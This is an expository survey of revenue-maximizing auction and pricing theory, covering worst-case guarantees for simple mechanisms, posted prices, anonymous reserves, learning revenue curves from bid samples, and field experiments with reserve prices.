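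| Distribution | Second-price, no reserve | Doubled price with probability 0.15 | 2.447 times the price with probability 0.194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed for every regular distribution | 50% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| Limiting triangular, R(q) = 1 − q | 50% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 80% | 74% | 71% |
| Exponential | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Nearly equal values | 100% | 85% | 81% |

The auction with the best guarantee earns the least in each of the last three rows. With uniform values, a seller who switches to it from the second-price auction loses about a ninth of the revenue. The switch improves results by at most a few percentage points on distributions where rare high values matter most, so it makes sense only if the seller considers such distributions plausible.

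Feldman, Friedler and Rubinstein (2018), in *99% Revenue via Enhanced Competition*, object to such guarantees in the sale of many items, where the best guarantees for simple mechanisms are lower still. They remark that no merchant would accept losing even half of the revenue, so they aim for 99% and ask how many extra buyers this takes. For a single item sold by a second-price auction without a reserve, the formula (n − 1)/n guarantees 99% only with 100 or more bidders, but five are enough if values are uniform on [0,1], and six if they are exponential.

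The guarantee is still useful to a seller who knows little about the distribution, because it bounds the gain from learning it. A seller with two regular bidders can at most double the revenue by learning the best reserve, and one with ten can raise it by at most a ninth. The worst cases also show that the most useful thing to learn is how often a bidder would accept the monopoly price. A seller who is confident that this probability is at least 1/2 can count on two thirds of the optimal revenue from two bidders without knowing anything else.

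Narrowing the class of distributions can also change which mechanism has the best guarantee. Allouah and Besbes proved that if the hazard rate never falls, no scale-invariant auction for two bidders guarantees more than the plain second-price auction. The advantage of the mixtures that do better over all regular distributions comes from revenue curves that peak near q = 0, which the hazard-rate condition rules out.

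Less is known about prices set from samples under the same condition. *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* (2026) reports that the best guarantee relative to the monopoly revenue is still unknown, for both deterministic and randomised prices. The paper gets exact answers by instead comparing revenue with that of perfectly personalised pricing, in which each buyer pays their full value.

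## Comparing mechanisms when bidders differ

When bidders' values come from different distributions, the optimal auction is not a second-price auction with one reserve. The seller has to compare marginal revenues using a separate revenue curve for each bidder, and sometimes sells to a bidder whose value is not the highest. Many sellers would rather post prices or treat all bidders alike. To measure how much revenue they lose by doing so, researchers compare these simpler mechanisms with an upper bound on the optimal revenue that is easy to compute from the revenue curves.

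### The ex ante relaxation

Suppose the seller only has to serve one bidder on average, instead of at most one every time. The literature calls this the ex ante relaxation, because the constraint applies before anyone knows the values. The bidders now affect each other only through the total probability of service. If the curves are concave, the most the seller can earn from bidder i with sale probability qᵢ is Rᵢ(qᵢ), so the best total is

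the maximum of ΣRᵢ(qᵢ), subject to Σqᵢ ≤ 1.

This is the problem Bulow and Roberts's monopolist faces when splitting a fixed supply between markets. As in their example, no single-item auction can earn more than the maximum. At the maximum, all bidders with some chance of winning have the same marginal revenue, since otherwise the seller could earn more by shifting a little probability from one to another. The solution is therefore a posted price for each bidder.

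If Alice's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's is uniform on [0,2], their revenue curves are q(1 − q) and 2q(1 − q). Both peak at q = 1/2, so the seller can reach both peaks while keeping the total probability of sale at 1. The prices are 1/2 for Alice and 1 for Bob, and the upper limit on expected revenue is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75.

The optimal auction earns less. Alice's marginal revenue is uniform between −1 and 1 and Bob's between −2 and 2, so the average of the highest positive one is

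∫₀¹ (1 − (1 + t)(2 + t)/8) dt + ∫₁² (1 − (2 + t)/4) dt = 31/48 ≈ 0.646.

Simpler ways of selling to the same two bidders compare as follows:

| Way of selling | Expected revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal auction | 0.646 | 100% |
| Bob first at 1.125, then Alice at 0.5 | 0.633 | 98% |
| Bob first at 1, then Alice at 0.5 | 0.625 | 97% |
| Second-price auction, reserves of 0.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob | 0.625 | 97% |
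| Alice first at 0.75, then Bob at 1 | 0.563 | 87% |
| Second-price auction, common reserve of 0.75 | 0.557 | 86% |
| One price of 0.816 for both | 0.544 | 84% |
| Alice first at 0.5, then Bob at 1 | 0.500 | 77% |
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 0.417 | 65% |

When the seller approaches the bidders in turn, the best price for the last one is that bidder's monopoly price. The best price for an earlier bidder is the one at which their marginal revenue equals what the seller expects to earn from the rest. The seller expects to earn 0.25 from Alice alone, so if Bob comes first, his price solves 2v − 2 = 0.25. The seller expects to earn 0.5 from Bob alone, so if Alice comes first, her price solves 2v − 1 = 0.5.

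### Posted prices in falling order

The seller can also offer the item at the prices from the ex ante relaxation, approaching the bidders in order of price, highest first, until someone accepts. With Alice and Bob this earns 0.625, which is five sixths of the upper limit of 0.75. If Alice were willing to buy exactly when Bob was not, the seller would earn the full 0.75. But their values are independent, so both are willing to buy a quarter of the time, and the seller then loses the 0.5 that Alice would have paid.

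The correlation gap is the largest possible ratio between the seller's revenue if exactly one bidder were willing to buy each time and the revenue when bidders are willing to buy independently. Hartline proves that it is e/(e − 1), so the posted prices earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the upper limit and so of the optimal revenue.

For the proof, number the bidders so that the prices fall, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, and let their sale probabilities add up to 1. (If they add up to less, include an imaginary bidder with a price of zero.) Choose the unit of money so that the upper limit Σpᵢqᵢ is 1. The seller reaches bidder i with probability

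cᵢ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qᵢ₋₁),

and earns Σcᵢqᵢpᵢ in total. Now change every price to 1 but keep the sale probabilities. The upper limit is still 1, and revenue falls by Σcᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − 1). This sum cannot be negative. The terms qᵢ(pᵢ − 1) add up to zero, and the positive ones come first, where the weights cᵢ are largest. So the seller earned at least as much before the change as after it. With equal prices, revenue is the probability that someone is willing to buy, and

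1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ) ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≥ 1 − 1/e,

because the product is largest when the probabilities are equal.

The guarantee also holds when some curves are not concave. The relaxation then uses the ironed curves R̄, and its solution may include a lottery between two prices. Hartline shows that the seller can arrange for at most one bidder to face such a lottery. One of the two prices earns at least as much as the lottery, so the seller can post that price instead.

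With k identical items, the guarantee rises to at least 1 − 1/√(2πk), which is 96% for a hundred items. It rises because the number of bidders willing to buy varies less relative to the supply as k grows.

### When the seller cannot choose the order

Shoppers choose when to arrive, and their order affects the seller's revenue. With prices of 0.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the seller earns 0.625 on average if Bob comes first but only 0.5 if Alice does.

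When bidders differ, Hartline uses the prophet inequality, a result about gambling. A gambler sees n random prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one on the spot. The gambler knows the distributions in advance, and a prophet also knows the prizes. The gambler can get, on average, at least half of what the prophet gets by accepting the first prize above a fixed threshold.

The seller's prizes are the bidders' marginal revenues. Let mᵢ be bidder i's marginal revenue, and let (mᵢ − t)⁺ be its excess over a threshold t, or zero if it does not exceed t. Let S be the sum over bidders of the expected value of (mᵢ − t)⁺. The highest marginal revenue is at most t plus the sum of the excesses, so the optimal auction's expected revenue is at most t + S.

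Suppose the seller offers each bidder the price at which their marginal revenue is t, and let χ be the probability that nobody accepts. Each sale brings in at least t, so sales contribute at least (1 − χ)t in expectation. The seller also collects the excess of bidder i's marginal revenue over t whenever all the other bidders would refuse, which has probability at least χ and does not depend on bidder i's value. If S is the sum of the bidders' expected excesses, revenue is therefore at least (1 − χ)t + χS in any order of arrival. S falls as t rises from zero, so S = t for some t. At that t, the optimal auction earns at most t + S = 2t, and the posted prices earn at least t.

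For Alice and Bob, t ≈ 0.406, so the prices are 0.703 for Alice and 1.203 for Bob. The seller earns 0.605 if Bob comes first and 0.546 if Alice does, both well above the guarantee.

Posted prices cannot guarantee more than half the optimal revenue when bidders arrive in the worst order. Suppose Carol's value is always 1 and Dave's has the equal-revenue distribution, so that Dave accepts any price p ≥ 1 with probability 1/p. If Dave comes first, the seller can offer him a price of 1,000 and then sell to Carol for 1 if he refuses, which earns 1.999 on average. If Carol comes first, the seller can only sell to her for 1 or turn her away and earn 1 on average from Dave.

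### A second-price auction with separate reserves

If all the bidders are present, the seller can run a second-price auction in which each bidder's reserve is their own monopoly price. It uses one number per bidder instead of a whole revenue curve. Hartline shows that it earns at least half of the optimal revenue when the bidders are regular.

The optimal revenue is the expected marginal revenue of the optimal auction's winner. The part from cases where the second-price auction with monopoly reserves sells to the same bidder is at most the second-price revenue, because the second-price winner never has a negative marginal revenue. When the winners differ, the optimal auction's winner has also met their reserve but has the lower value. The second-price winner therefore pays at least that value, which is at least the optimal winner's marginal revenue. The part from these cases is also at most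 the second-price revenue, so the optimal revenue is at most twice the second-price revenue.

The example of Carol and Dave again shows that the guarantee cannot be improved. A slight change to Dave's distribution makes 1 his only monopoly price. With a reserve of 1 for each bidder, Dave wins and pays 1, while the optimal auction earns almost 2.

### One price for everyone

Customers may find it unfair to be charged different prices, and some sellers cannot tell their customers apart. With one price for all, the order of arrival affects who buys but not the revenue. A single price can lose half of the optimal revenue, as in the example of Carol and Dave, where any price of 1 or more earns 1. The loss can be larger with more bidders.

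Alaei, Hartline and colleagues looked for the worst case of a single price compared with the upper limit from the ex ante relaxation, where each bidder i contributes one point (qᵢ, Rᵢ(qᵢ)). They replaced each concave revenue curve with the triangle that has its peak at that point. The triangle lies on or below the original curve, so the upper limit stays the same, but each bidder's chance of accepting any given price can only fall. The revenue from a single price can therefore only fall relative to the upper limit, so the worst case must consist of triangles.

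The triangles for Alice and Bob peak at q = 1/2, with heights 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. The upper limit is still 0.75, but the best single price is now 1, which only Bob ever accepts. It earns 0.5, down from 0.544.

Each bidder now has only two numbers, a top value and the probability of having it. Choose the unit of money so that the best single price earns 1. Alaei, Hartline and colleagues show that in the worst case every price p above a certain level earns exactly 1, which means that everyone refuses p with probability 1 − 1/p. One bidder has the limiting triangular curve R(q) = 1 − q and refuses p with probability p/(p + 1). All the others are tiny. A tiny bidder whose curve peaks at height r refuses any price p up to their top value with probability close to e^(−r/p). If V(p) is the total height of the peaks of the tiny bidders with top values of at least p, then

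p/(p + 1) · e^(−V(p)/p) = 1 − 1/p, so V(p) = p·ln(p²/(p² − 1)).

Adding tiny bidders with lower and lower top values raises V until the sale probabilities add up to 1, at p ≈ 1.13, where V is about 1.718. Including the 1 from the large bidder gives an upper limit of about 2.718 times the revenue from the best single price. This matches e to the precision of the calculation, although the paper identifies no standard series or limit for e that would explain the match. The worst ratio is already 2.51 with five bidders and 2.62 with ten.

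Feng and colleagues point out that the argument assumes only that the bidders' curves are concave and never negative. The factor e therefore applies in any setting with such curves, including some with budgets or risk aversion.

The upper limit exceeds what an auction can earn, so the revenue lost by using a single price is less than its shortfall from that limit. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing*, proved that the optimal auction earns at most 2.62 times as much as the best single price when bidders are regular, and that no smaller bound holds. The best single price therefore earns at least about 38% of the optimal revenue.

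In their proof, Jin and colleagues gradually change all the distributions together until they reach a limit with infinitely many tiny bidders. They could not start from triangles because the optimal auction's revenue depends on the slope of each curve at every quantile up to the peak, whereas the upper limit depends on only one point of each curve. Replacing Alice's and Bob's curves with triangles lowers the optimal revenue from 0.646 to 0.625. It also lowers the revenue from a single price, so in general the ratio could move either way.

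Earlier work had found the same factor of 2.62 between the revenue from the best sequence of personal prices and the revenue from the best single price. So in the worst case, the seller's loss is entirely due to charging everyone the same price, and an auction would earn no more than personal prices.

### One reserve for everyone

A second-price auction with a common reserve earns at least as much as a single price set at the same level, because both sell whenever someone's value reaches that level and competition can only raise the auction's price. The 38% guarantee therefore also applies to the auction. Feng and Jin report that the exact guaranteed share for regular bidders is unknown but lies between 38.2% and 46.3%. They also report that, for any distributions, the best single price earns at least 6/π², about 61%, of what the best common reserve does.

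The distributions that are worst for a single price are not the worst for a common reserve. Alaei, Hartline and colleagues simulated their worst cases for a single price with 5,000 bidders. The optimal auction earned 2.23 times as much as the best single price, but only 1.61 times as much as the auction with the best common reserve.

Hartline applies these results to eBay, where public ratings distinguish buyers but all of them face the same reserve. He argues that eBay would have changed its format if a common reserve were very costly, and that the theorems give some justification for keeping the format. A guarantee below one half is weak support by itself. The 86% that a common reserve earns from Alice and Bob is more encouraging, but it is only one example.

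### Many units and large markets

With more units for sale, a single price can do much worse. Jin and Li consider k units and k bidders whose values are known to be 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/k. Charging each bidder their value earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is about 7.5 for a thousand units. A single price of 1/i sells i units and earns 1, whatever i is. *Tight Revenue Gaps among Multi-Unit Mechanisms* (2021) shows that for regular bidders the worst-case ratio of optimal revenue to single-price revenue is proportional to log k, even if the ex ante relaxation is the benchmark.

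In this example, the first bidder alone provides more than an eighth of the revenue from a thousand units. Jin and Li exclude such cases by studying large markets, in which each bidder's monopoly revenue is a negligible share of the optimal revenue. With one unit for sale, the optimal revenue is then at most about 2.476 times the revenue from a single price. The ratio is at most 2.29, 2.20 and 2.15 for two, three and four units, and its worst case approaches 2 as the number of units grows.

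The one-unit figure is below 2.62 because the worst case for 2.62 includes one large bidder, who refuses a price p with probability p/(p + 1). If many tiny bidders with the same total revenue replace that bidder, the probability that they all refuse is smaller, e^(−1/p), so a single price sells more often.

Triangular revenue curves are again the worst case, even against the optimal auction. Jin and Li cut the rising part of each bidder's curve into short pieces and replace each piece with a separate tiny bidder who has a triangular curve. In a large market, any one bidder is so unlikely to buy at a relevant price that this replacement barely changes the revenue of either mechanism.

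The limit of 2 has the same cause as the loss with Carol and Dave. Suppose a seller has k units and there are plenty of bidders who would pay exactly 1. There is also a crowd of bidders with rare high values, and for any p above 1, an average of k/p of them would pay p. A price of 1 sells everything and earns k, and any higher price also earns about k. A seller who charges the crowd a very high price and sells the remaining units at 1 earns almost 2k. Jin and Li conclude that the gains from charging different groups different prices are mild in large markets. They are mild compared with log k, but in this example they nearly double revenue.

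### Curves that are not concave

When bidders differ and their distributions are unrestricted, a single price guarantees only 1/n of the optimal revenue, and so does a common reserve. Alaei, Hartline and colleagues prove this with n bidders who each have one possible positive value. For example, suppose three bidders have values of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 with probabilities 1/100, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000, and otherwise value the item at zero. Offering each bidder their own price, highest first, earns almost 3. A single price of 100 earns 1.01, and a single price of 10,000 or 1,000,000 earns about 1.

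Feng and Jin's quasi-regular distributions avoid this collapse. Their revenue curves, which need not be concave, satisfy

R(s) ≥ R(q)·(1 − s)/(1 − q) for every s above q.

A triangle with its peak at any point on the curve, not just the highest, therefore fits under the curve, as the replacement by triangles requires.

This is enough for comparisons with personal prices, because each of them corresponds to a point on the bidder's actual curve. The optimal auction may also use lotteries, which correspond to points on the ironed curve above it, and there the exact guarantee is still open. The table gives guaranteed shares of the optimal revenue when bidders differ:

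| Mechanism | Regular | Quasi-regular | Any distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prices, highest first | at least 63% | at least 63% | at least 63% |
| Personal prices, worst order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second-price auction, common reserve | 38.2% to 46.3% | 27.7% to 46.3% | 1/n |
| One price for everyone | 38.2% | 27.7% to 38.2% | 1/n |

Feng and Jin conjecture that the figures for regular bidders also hold for quasi-regular ones.

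The highest of several independent quasi-regular values is also always quasi-regular, whereas the highest of several independent regular values may not be regular. This matters when a seller posts one price to a group, because the revenue depends only on the group's highest value. For example, if one bidder's value is always 2 and another's has the equal-revenue distribution, both are regular, but the higher of the two values is not.

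Feng and Jin use this to extend two results from bidders with the same distribution to bidders with different ones, provided the comparison is with the best common reserve. If the seller adds a new bidder with the same distribution as an existing one, and chooses the best bidder to copy, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least as much as the auction with the best common reserve earns from the original bidders. With a second Bob, the auction earns 0.79, compared with 0.557 from Alice and the original Bob with a reserve of 0.75. This is also more than the optimal auction earns from the original pair, but adding a copy does not always beat the optimal auction. For regular bidders, the guaranteed share of the optimal revenue is somewhere between 38% and 64%.

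The other result is for a seller who knows only the highest value from one earlier group of bidders with the same distributions. Posting that value as the price for everyone earns at least half as much as the auction with the best common reserve, and no deterministic price based on the same information guarantees a larger fraction. With Alice and Bob, it earns 0.40, which is 72% of the revenue with the best common reserve.

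## Learning the revenue curve from bid data

A seller who does not know a bidder's revenue curve can estimate it from what earlier bidders were willing to pay. The simplest data come from second-price auctions without a reserve, where bids equal values and the losing bids are recorded.

### Plotting the curve

Sort m values from highest to lowest and write v₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th highest. A share i/m of the sample is at least v₍ᵢ₎, so the seller plots the points

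(i/m, (i/m)·v₍ᵢ₎).

The height of each point is the average revenue per bidder that the price v₍ᵢ₎ would have earned from the sample. Here are ten values drawn from the uniform distribution on [0,100], whose true revenue curve is 100q(1 − q). The last column is used later.

| Value | i/m | Plotted height | True revenue at this price | Height with a safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
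| 82 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| 74 | 0.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 11.5 |
| 66 | 0.4 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 16.2 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 17.4 |
| 45 | 0.6 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| 38 | 0.7 | 26.6 | 23.6 | 21.1 |
| 27 | 0.8 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| 14 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The highest point is at a price of 45, which has a true revenue of 24.75, or 99% of the maximum of 25. The plotted curve dips at the fifth and ninth points, although the true curve is concave. Sample curves usually have such dips, so a seller who wants to rank bidders by marginal revenue has to iron the curve even when the distribution is regular.

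### The false peak on the left

Now suppose that one bidder in a thousand is a collector who would pay 400, and that the sample includes a collector in place of the 95. The first point rises to 40. The seller would then post a price of 400, which earns an average of only 0.4 per bidder.

We can use quantiles to calculate how common such errors are. If v₍ᵢ₎ has true quantile q, the price v₍ᵢ₎ earns q·v₍ᵢ₎, so the plotted height is (i/m)/q times the true revenue. Quantiles are uniformly distributed whatever the distribution of values, so the distribution of this ratio depends only on the rank i and the sample size m. In a large sample, the point for the highest value is at least twice its true height 39% of the time. For the fifth-highest value this happens 11% of the time, for the tenth 3%, and for the twentieth 0.3%.

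A larger sample does not fix this, because every sample has a highest value. Take the regular distribution with R(q) = 1/2 + q up to q = 1/2 and R(q) = 2(1 − q) beyond it. The best price, 2, earns revenue of 1, while extremely high prices earn about 1/2. However large the sample, the highest plotted point lies near q = 0 about half the time, so a seller who uses the price at that point earns only about 3/4 on average.

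Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, discard the highest samples, which make up a small share s of the total. The remaining values keep their ranks, so in the example 82 is still plotted at quantile 0.2 and the peak returns to 45. If the true curve is concave, this loses little revenue. Even if the true peak lies within the discarded share, the triangle under the curve implies that the price with quantile s earns at least a fraction 1 − s of the monopoly revenue.

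How many of the highest bids to discard depends on the class of distributions. With a monotone hazard rate, the seller need not discard any, because the revenue curve never peaks at a quantile below 1/e. Regular distributions need a cut-off, and distributions with a known highest value need a different one. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) gives a rule that does not require the seller to know the class. The seller lowers each estimated quantile by about √(q(1 − q)/m), its typical sampling error, and then chooses the best auction for the resulting distribution.

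The last column of the table does this with a margin of that size (theirs is somewhat larger). The suggested price is now 38, which earns 94% of the maximum, slightly less than before, but a collector at 400 would now produce a point with a height of only 2. The rule relies on a monotonicity result, which says that an auction that is optimal for a distribution of lower values earns at least as much from the true bidders as it would from bidders drawn from that distribution.

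### How many samples a seller needs

No fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution, because high values can be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a value is M² with probability 1/M and zero otherwise. For large M, the samples are almost certainly all zeros, so the seller can't learn the best price from them. Researchers therefore fix a class of distributions and ask how many samples guarantee a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue.

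For n bidders with different regular distributions, Cole and Roughgarden proved that about n¹⁰/ε⁷ samples from each bidder suffice and that at least the order of n/ε are necessary. The gap was enormous. With two bidders and ε = 0.1, the first expression is ten billion and the second is 20, leaving out constants and logarithms. Guo and colleagues closed it for all the usual classes. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden had already settled the case of a single bidder. The table shows how the numbers grow, again without constants and logarithms:

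| Class of distributions | One bidder | n unlike bidders, samples from each |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1/ε³ | n/ε³ |
| Monotone hazard rate | 1/ε^(3/2) | n/ε² |
| Any, with values between 1 and H | H/ε² | nH/ε² |
| Any, with values between 0 and 1 (ε is a loss in money, not a share) | 1/ε² | n/ε² |

Halving the permitted revenue loss multiplies the required sample size by eight for regular distributions, but by less than three for a single bidder whose value distribution has a monotone hazard rate.

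The factor n comes from having to compare bidders. In the hard case that Guo and colleagues construct, one bidder has a known value and wins by default. Each of the others has one of two similar distributions. When such a bidder's value falls in a certain range, the bidder should beat the default winner under one distribution but not under the other. A value falls in that range with probability only about 1/n, so most samples don't help determine which distribution the bidder has.

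Cole and Roughgarden's construction uses the top of the distribution. When a bidder reports a value higher than any in the sample, the seller can't tell whether it is the highest possible value, where marginal revenue equals the value, or a point on a long tail, where marginal revenue may be negative.

If all bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, the seller only has to learn the monopoly price, and the number of samples need not grow with the number of bidders n. When the distributions differ, learning a simple auction still takes less data than learning the optimal one. *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* (2019) shows that learning the best common reserve takes as many samples as learning the best price for one bidder, up to a logarithmic factor. However, a second-price auction with that reserve may earn well under half of the optimal revenue.

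*Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2021) cites the result that finding a near-optimal price takes fewer samples than estimating the optimal revenue to the same accuracy. The shape of the revenue curve makes this plausible. Near a rounded peak, a modest error in the price barely changes the revenue, but an error in the estimated height of the curve causes an equal error in the revenue estimate.

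### Ironing from data

If the true distribution is irregular, the seller must also learn where to iron. *Ironing in the Dark* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2018) studies this problem for bidders whose values all come from the same distribution, which can be any distribution with a known upper limit H.

They avoid estimating marginal revenue, which would require the density. Whatever intervals and reserve the seller chooses, the auction earns what the height formula gives for a modified revenue curve. This curve follows R, except that it is straight across each ironed interval and flat beyond the reserve. With y(q) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the revenue lost by choosing badly is therefore

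n∫(−y′(q))·(best modified curve − chosen modified curve) dq.

This is a weighted area between two curves. The total weight is n, so the loss is at most n times the largest vertical gap. The gap is small if the estimated quantiles are accurate, because an error of e in the quantile of a price moves the height by at most e·H. Their bound on the total loss, with probability 1 − δ, is

3nH·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

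With two bidders, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 8% of H. That is loose for so much data, since the optimal revenue with uniform values on [0,1] is only 42% of H. But the bound holds for every distribution on the range.

Pooling slightly too many values can lose far more revenue than pooling slightly too few. In an example from *Ironing in the Dark*, ten bidders each have a value of 5 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 1. The optimal auction pools the values from 1 up to, but not including, 5. The price is 1 if nobody has the high value, 4.6 if one bidder does, and 5 if several do, so the seller earns 3.45 on average. If the pool instead extends slightly above 5, all ten bidders tie and the item always sells for 1, which is less than the average of 2.06 from a second-price auction without pooling. Stopping the pool slightly below 5 loses almost no revenue, so the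 paper's algorithm guards against pooling too far.

### Estimating the revenue of an auction not yet run

In many auctions the winner pays their own bid, so the recorded bids are not the bidders' values. The classical remedy is to infer each bidder's value by assuming that the bid was a best response to the other bidders. This requires the density of the bids, which the analyst must estimate by smoothing. Chawla, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Redesign*, estimate the revenue of one auction directly from the bids in another, without first inferring values.

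The all-pay auction shows how. Let b(q) be the equilibrium bid at quantile q and y(q) the allocation rule of the current auction. As in Ding's all-pay auction, a slightly higher bid must exactly pay for itself, so

v(q) = b′(q)/y′(q).

Let z(q) be the allocation rule of the proposed auction. If the weakest type never wins in it, the height formula gives one bidder's expected payment as ∫(−z′(q))·q·v(q) dq. Substituting for v(q) turns this into

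∫w(q)·(−b′(q)) dq, where w(q) = q·z′(q)/y′(q).

The distribution of values no longer appears in the formula. The weights w depend only on the rules of the two auctions, because when bidders are alike, the chance of winning at each quantile is the same for every distribution. To use the formula, the seller sorts N bids, multiplies the gap between the i-th highest bid and the next one by w(i/N), and adds up the results, which gives a weighted sum of the sorted bids.

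Suppose three symmetric bidders compete for two units in an all-pay auction, and the seller is considering offering only one. Then y(q) = 1 − q² and z(q) = (1 − q)², so w(q) = 1 − q, and the sum reduces to the highest bid minus the average bid. If values are exponential with mean 1, the highest equilibrium bid is 1/2 and the average is 2/9. The predicted revenue from one unit is 3(1/2 − 2/9) = 5/6, compared with 3(2/9) = 2/3 from the current auction. These match the revenues of 0.83 and 0.67 calculated earlier from the revenue curve, but a seller could get them from the bids without knowing that values are exponential.

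The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and in the paper's simulations the method worked best without smoothing. The method assumes symmetric bidders with bounded values who bid in equilibrium. It fails if the current auction has a reserve or a pooled interval, because y is flat there and computing w means dividing by zero. Bidders with different values behave identically in these regions, so their bids can't be used to tell them apart. The auction that earns the most is therefore a poor one to learn from. Chawla and colleagues suggest limiting the supply instead of setting a reserve, which earns nearly as much and keeps every bidder's bid informative.

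The same formula corrects a common mistake in online experiments. A company that tests auction B against auction A usually collects one bid from each advertiser and then picks the format at random, so advertisers choose their bids for the mixture. The average revenue under each format is therefore not what that auction would earn if run alone. *A/B Testing of Auctions* (2016), an earlier manuscript from the same project, notes that with fixed bids a pay-your-bid auction always earns more when it sells more, whereas in equilibrium selling more may lower the bids. The estimator recovers B's equilibrium revenue from the bids in the mixture. If B runs only a fraction ε of the time, the estimator's error grows like log(1/ε), compared with √(1/ε) for an ideal test in which advertisers bid separately in each format.

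### Bids hidden by past reserves

A reserve also hides part of the curve in second-price auctions. If every past auction had a reserve of at least λ, bidders with values below λ never bid, so the seller can learn the curve only from q = 0 up to the quantile of λ. More auctions at the same reserves would not reveal the rest.

Marla and colleagues assume that the seller knows how many potential bidders stayed away and that values have a monotone hazard rate. Under these assumptions, the seller can still find the best reserve in two situations. In the simpler one, marginal revenue at λ is zero or negative, so the peak of the revenue curve lies in the observed part. The best reserve is then at or above λ, whatever the unobserved part looks like.

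The other depends on h₀, the hazard rate just above λ. Under the assumption, the hazard rate below λ cannot exceed h₀, so the share of bidders who stay away is at most 1 − e^(−λh₀). If the observed share equals this limit, the hazard rate must be h₀ at every value below λ. The whole curve is then known, and the best reserve is 1/h₀ if that is below λ.

Between these cases, the data are consistent with more than one best reserve. Suppose λ = 1, h₀ = 2 and 78% of bidders stay away, where the limit is 86%. Two possibilities then produce exactly the same records. If the hazard rate is a constant 1.5 below λ, the best reserve is 2/3. If nobody has a value below 1/4 and the hazard rate is 2 from there on, the best reserve is 1/2.

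The paper's answer is the reserve with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions that fit the data. A reserve may be too high for one distribution and too low for another, and the best reserve makes the worst loss from being too high equal to the worst loss from being too low. With three bidders this reserve is about 0.621, and it loses less than 1% of the optimal revenue in both cases above. Keeping the old reserve of 1 would lose about 6% in the first case and 16% in the second.

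The compromise depends on the data only through h₀ and the share of bidders who stay away. If at least two values exceed λ, every reserve up to λ yields the same price, so how high those values are doesn't affect the comparison between such reserves. Reusing λ always has a larger worst-case loss than the compromise. The estimate of h₀ converges more slowly than the estimate of the share, because h₀ is a density at the edge of the observed data. The extra loss from estimation shrinks like N^(−2/5), where N is the number of bidders who faced the reserve λ.

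The smallest worst-case loss depends a good deal on the shape assumption. In one of the paper's simulated examples, it is 1.65% of the optimal revenue if the seller assumes a monotone hazard rate, 4.7% if the seller assumes only regularity, and 22% if the seller assumes nothing.

Marla and colleagues tried the method on eBay auctions of a handheld computer, the Palm Pilot M515. In 132 of them the opening bid, which acts as a reserve, was at most a dollar, so nearly every bidder is visible. They used those bidders to score the reserves that a seller would have chosen from the records of other auctions, where sellers had set higher opening bids. The table shows the revenue lost in simulated auctions with three bidders, as a percentage of the best achievable:

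| Opening bid | Bidders below it | Reusing the opening bid | Their rule | Fitting a Weibull distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 7.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| $50 | 14% | 6.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| $100 | 31% | 3.6 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| $150 | 48% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| $175 | 58% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| $200 | 70% | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| $215 | 78% | 25.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| $240 | 90% | 53.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The 54% loss from reusing a $240 opening bid depends on having only three bidders, in which case the item would go unsold 73% of the time. The real auctions with low opening bids averaged 12.5 bidders, and with that many it would go unsold only about a quarter of the time.

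eBay does not record who stayed away, so the researchers assumed 12.5 potential bidders in every auction. Auctions with opening bids between $10 and $100 attracted fewer than that for other reasons. This contributed to the failure at $50, where the rule wrongly concluded that the peak was hidden. Records for two other products, game consoles and watches, did not fit the monotone-hazard-rate assumption, and for the consoles the rule lost heavily at the highest reserve tested.

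Sometimes a seller has only the final prices, which in an ascending auction are roughly the second-highest values. If the bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution F, the distribution of these prices determines F and so the whole revenue curve. Tang and Wang (2026) show in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* that the seller can safely infer F this way even when the bidders' distributions may differ. If the inferred F is regular above its optimal reserve, a second-price auction with that reserve maximizes worst-case revenue among mechanisms in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The worst case covers all independent value distributions that could have produced the prices.

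### Field experiments with reserve prices

Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, tested estimated reserves in Yahoo's auctions for search advertisements, where each search term is a separate market. According to Chawla and colleagues, Ostrovsky and Schwarz assumed that advertisers' values for each term follow a lognormal distribution, estimated its parameters from past bids and calculated the best reserve. They then set reserves somewhat below the calculated ones, compared revenue across terms with the old and the new reserves, and found that revenue rose substantially.

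*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a second experiment, which varied reserve prices in a large publisher's ad auctions. Reserves raised the publisher's revenue by 35% compared with no reserve.

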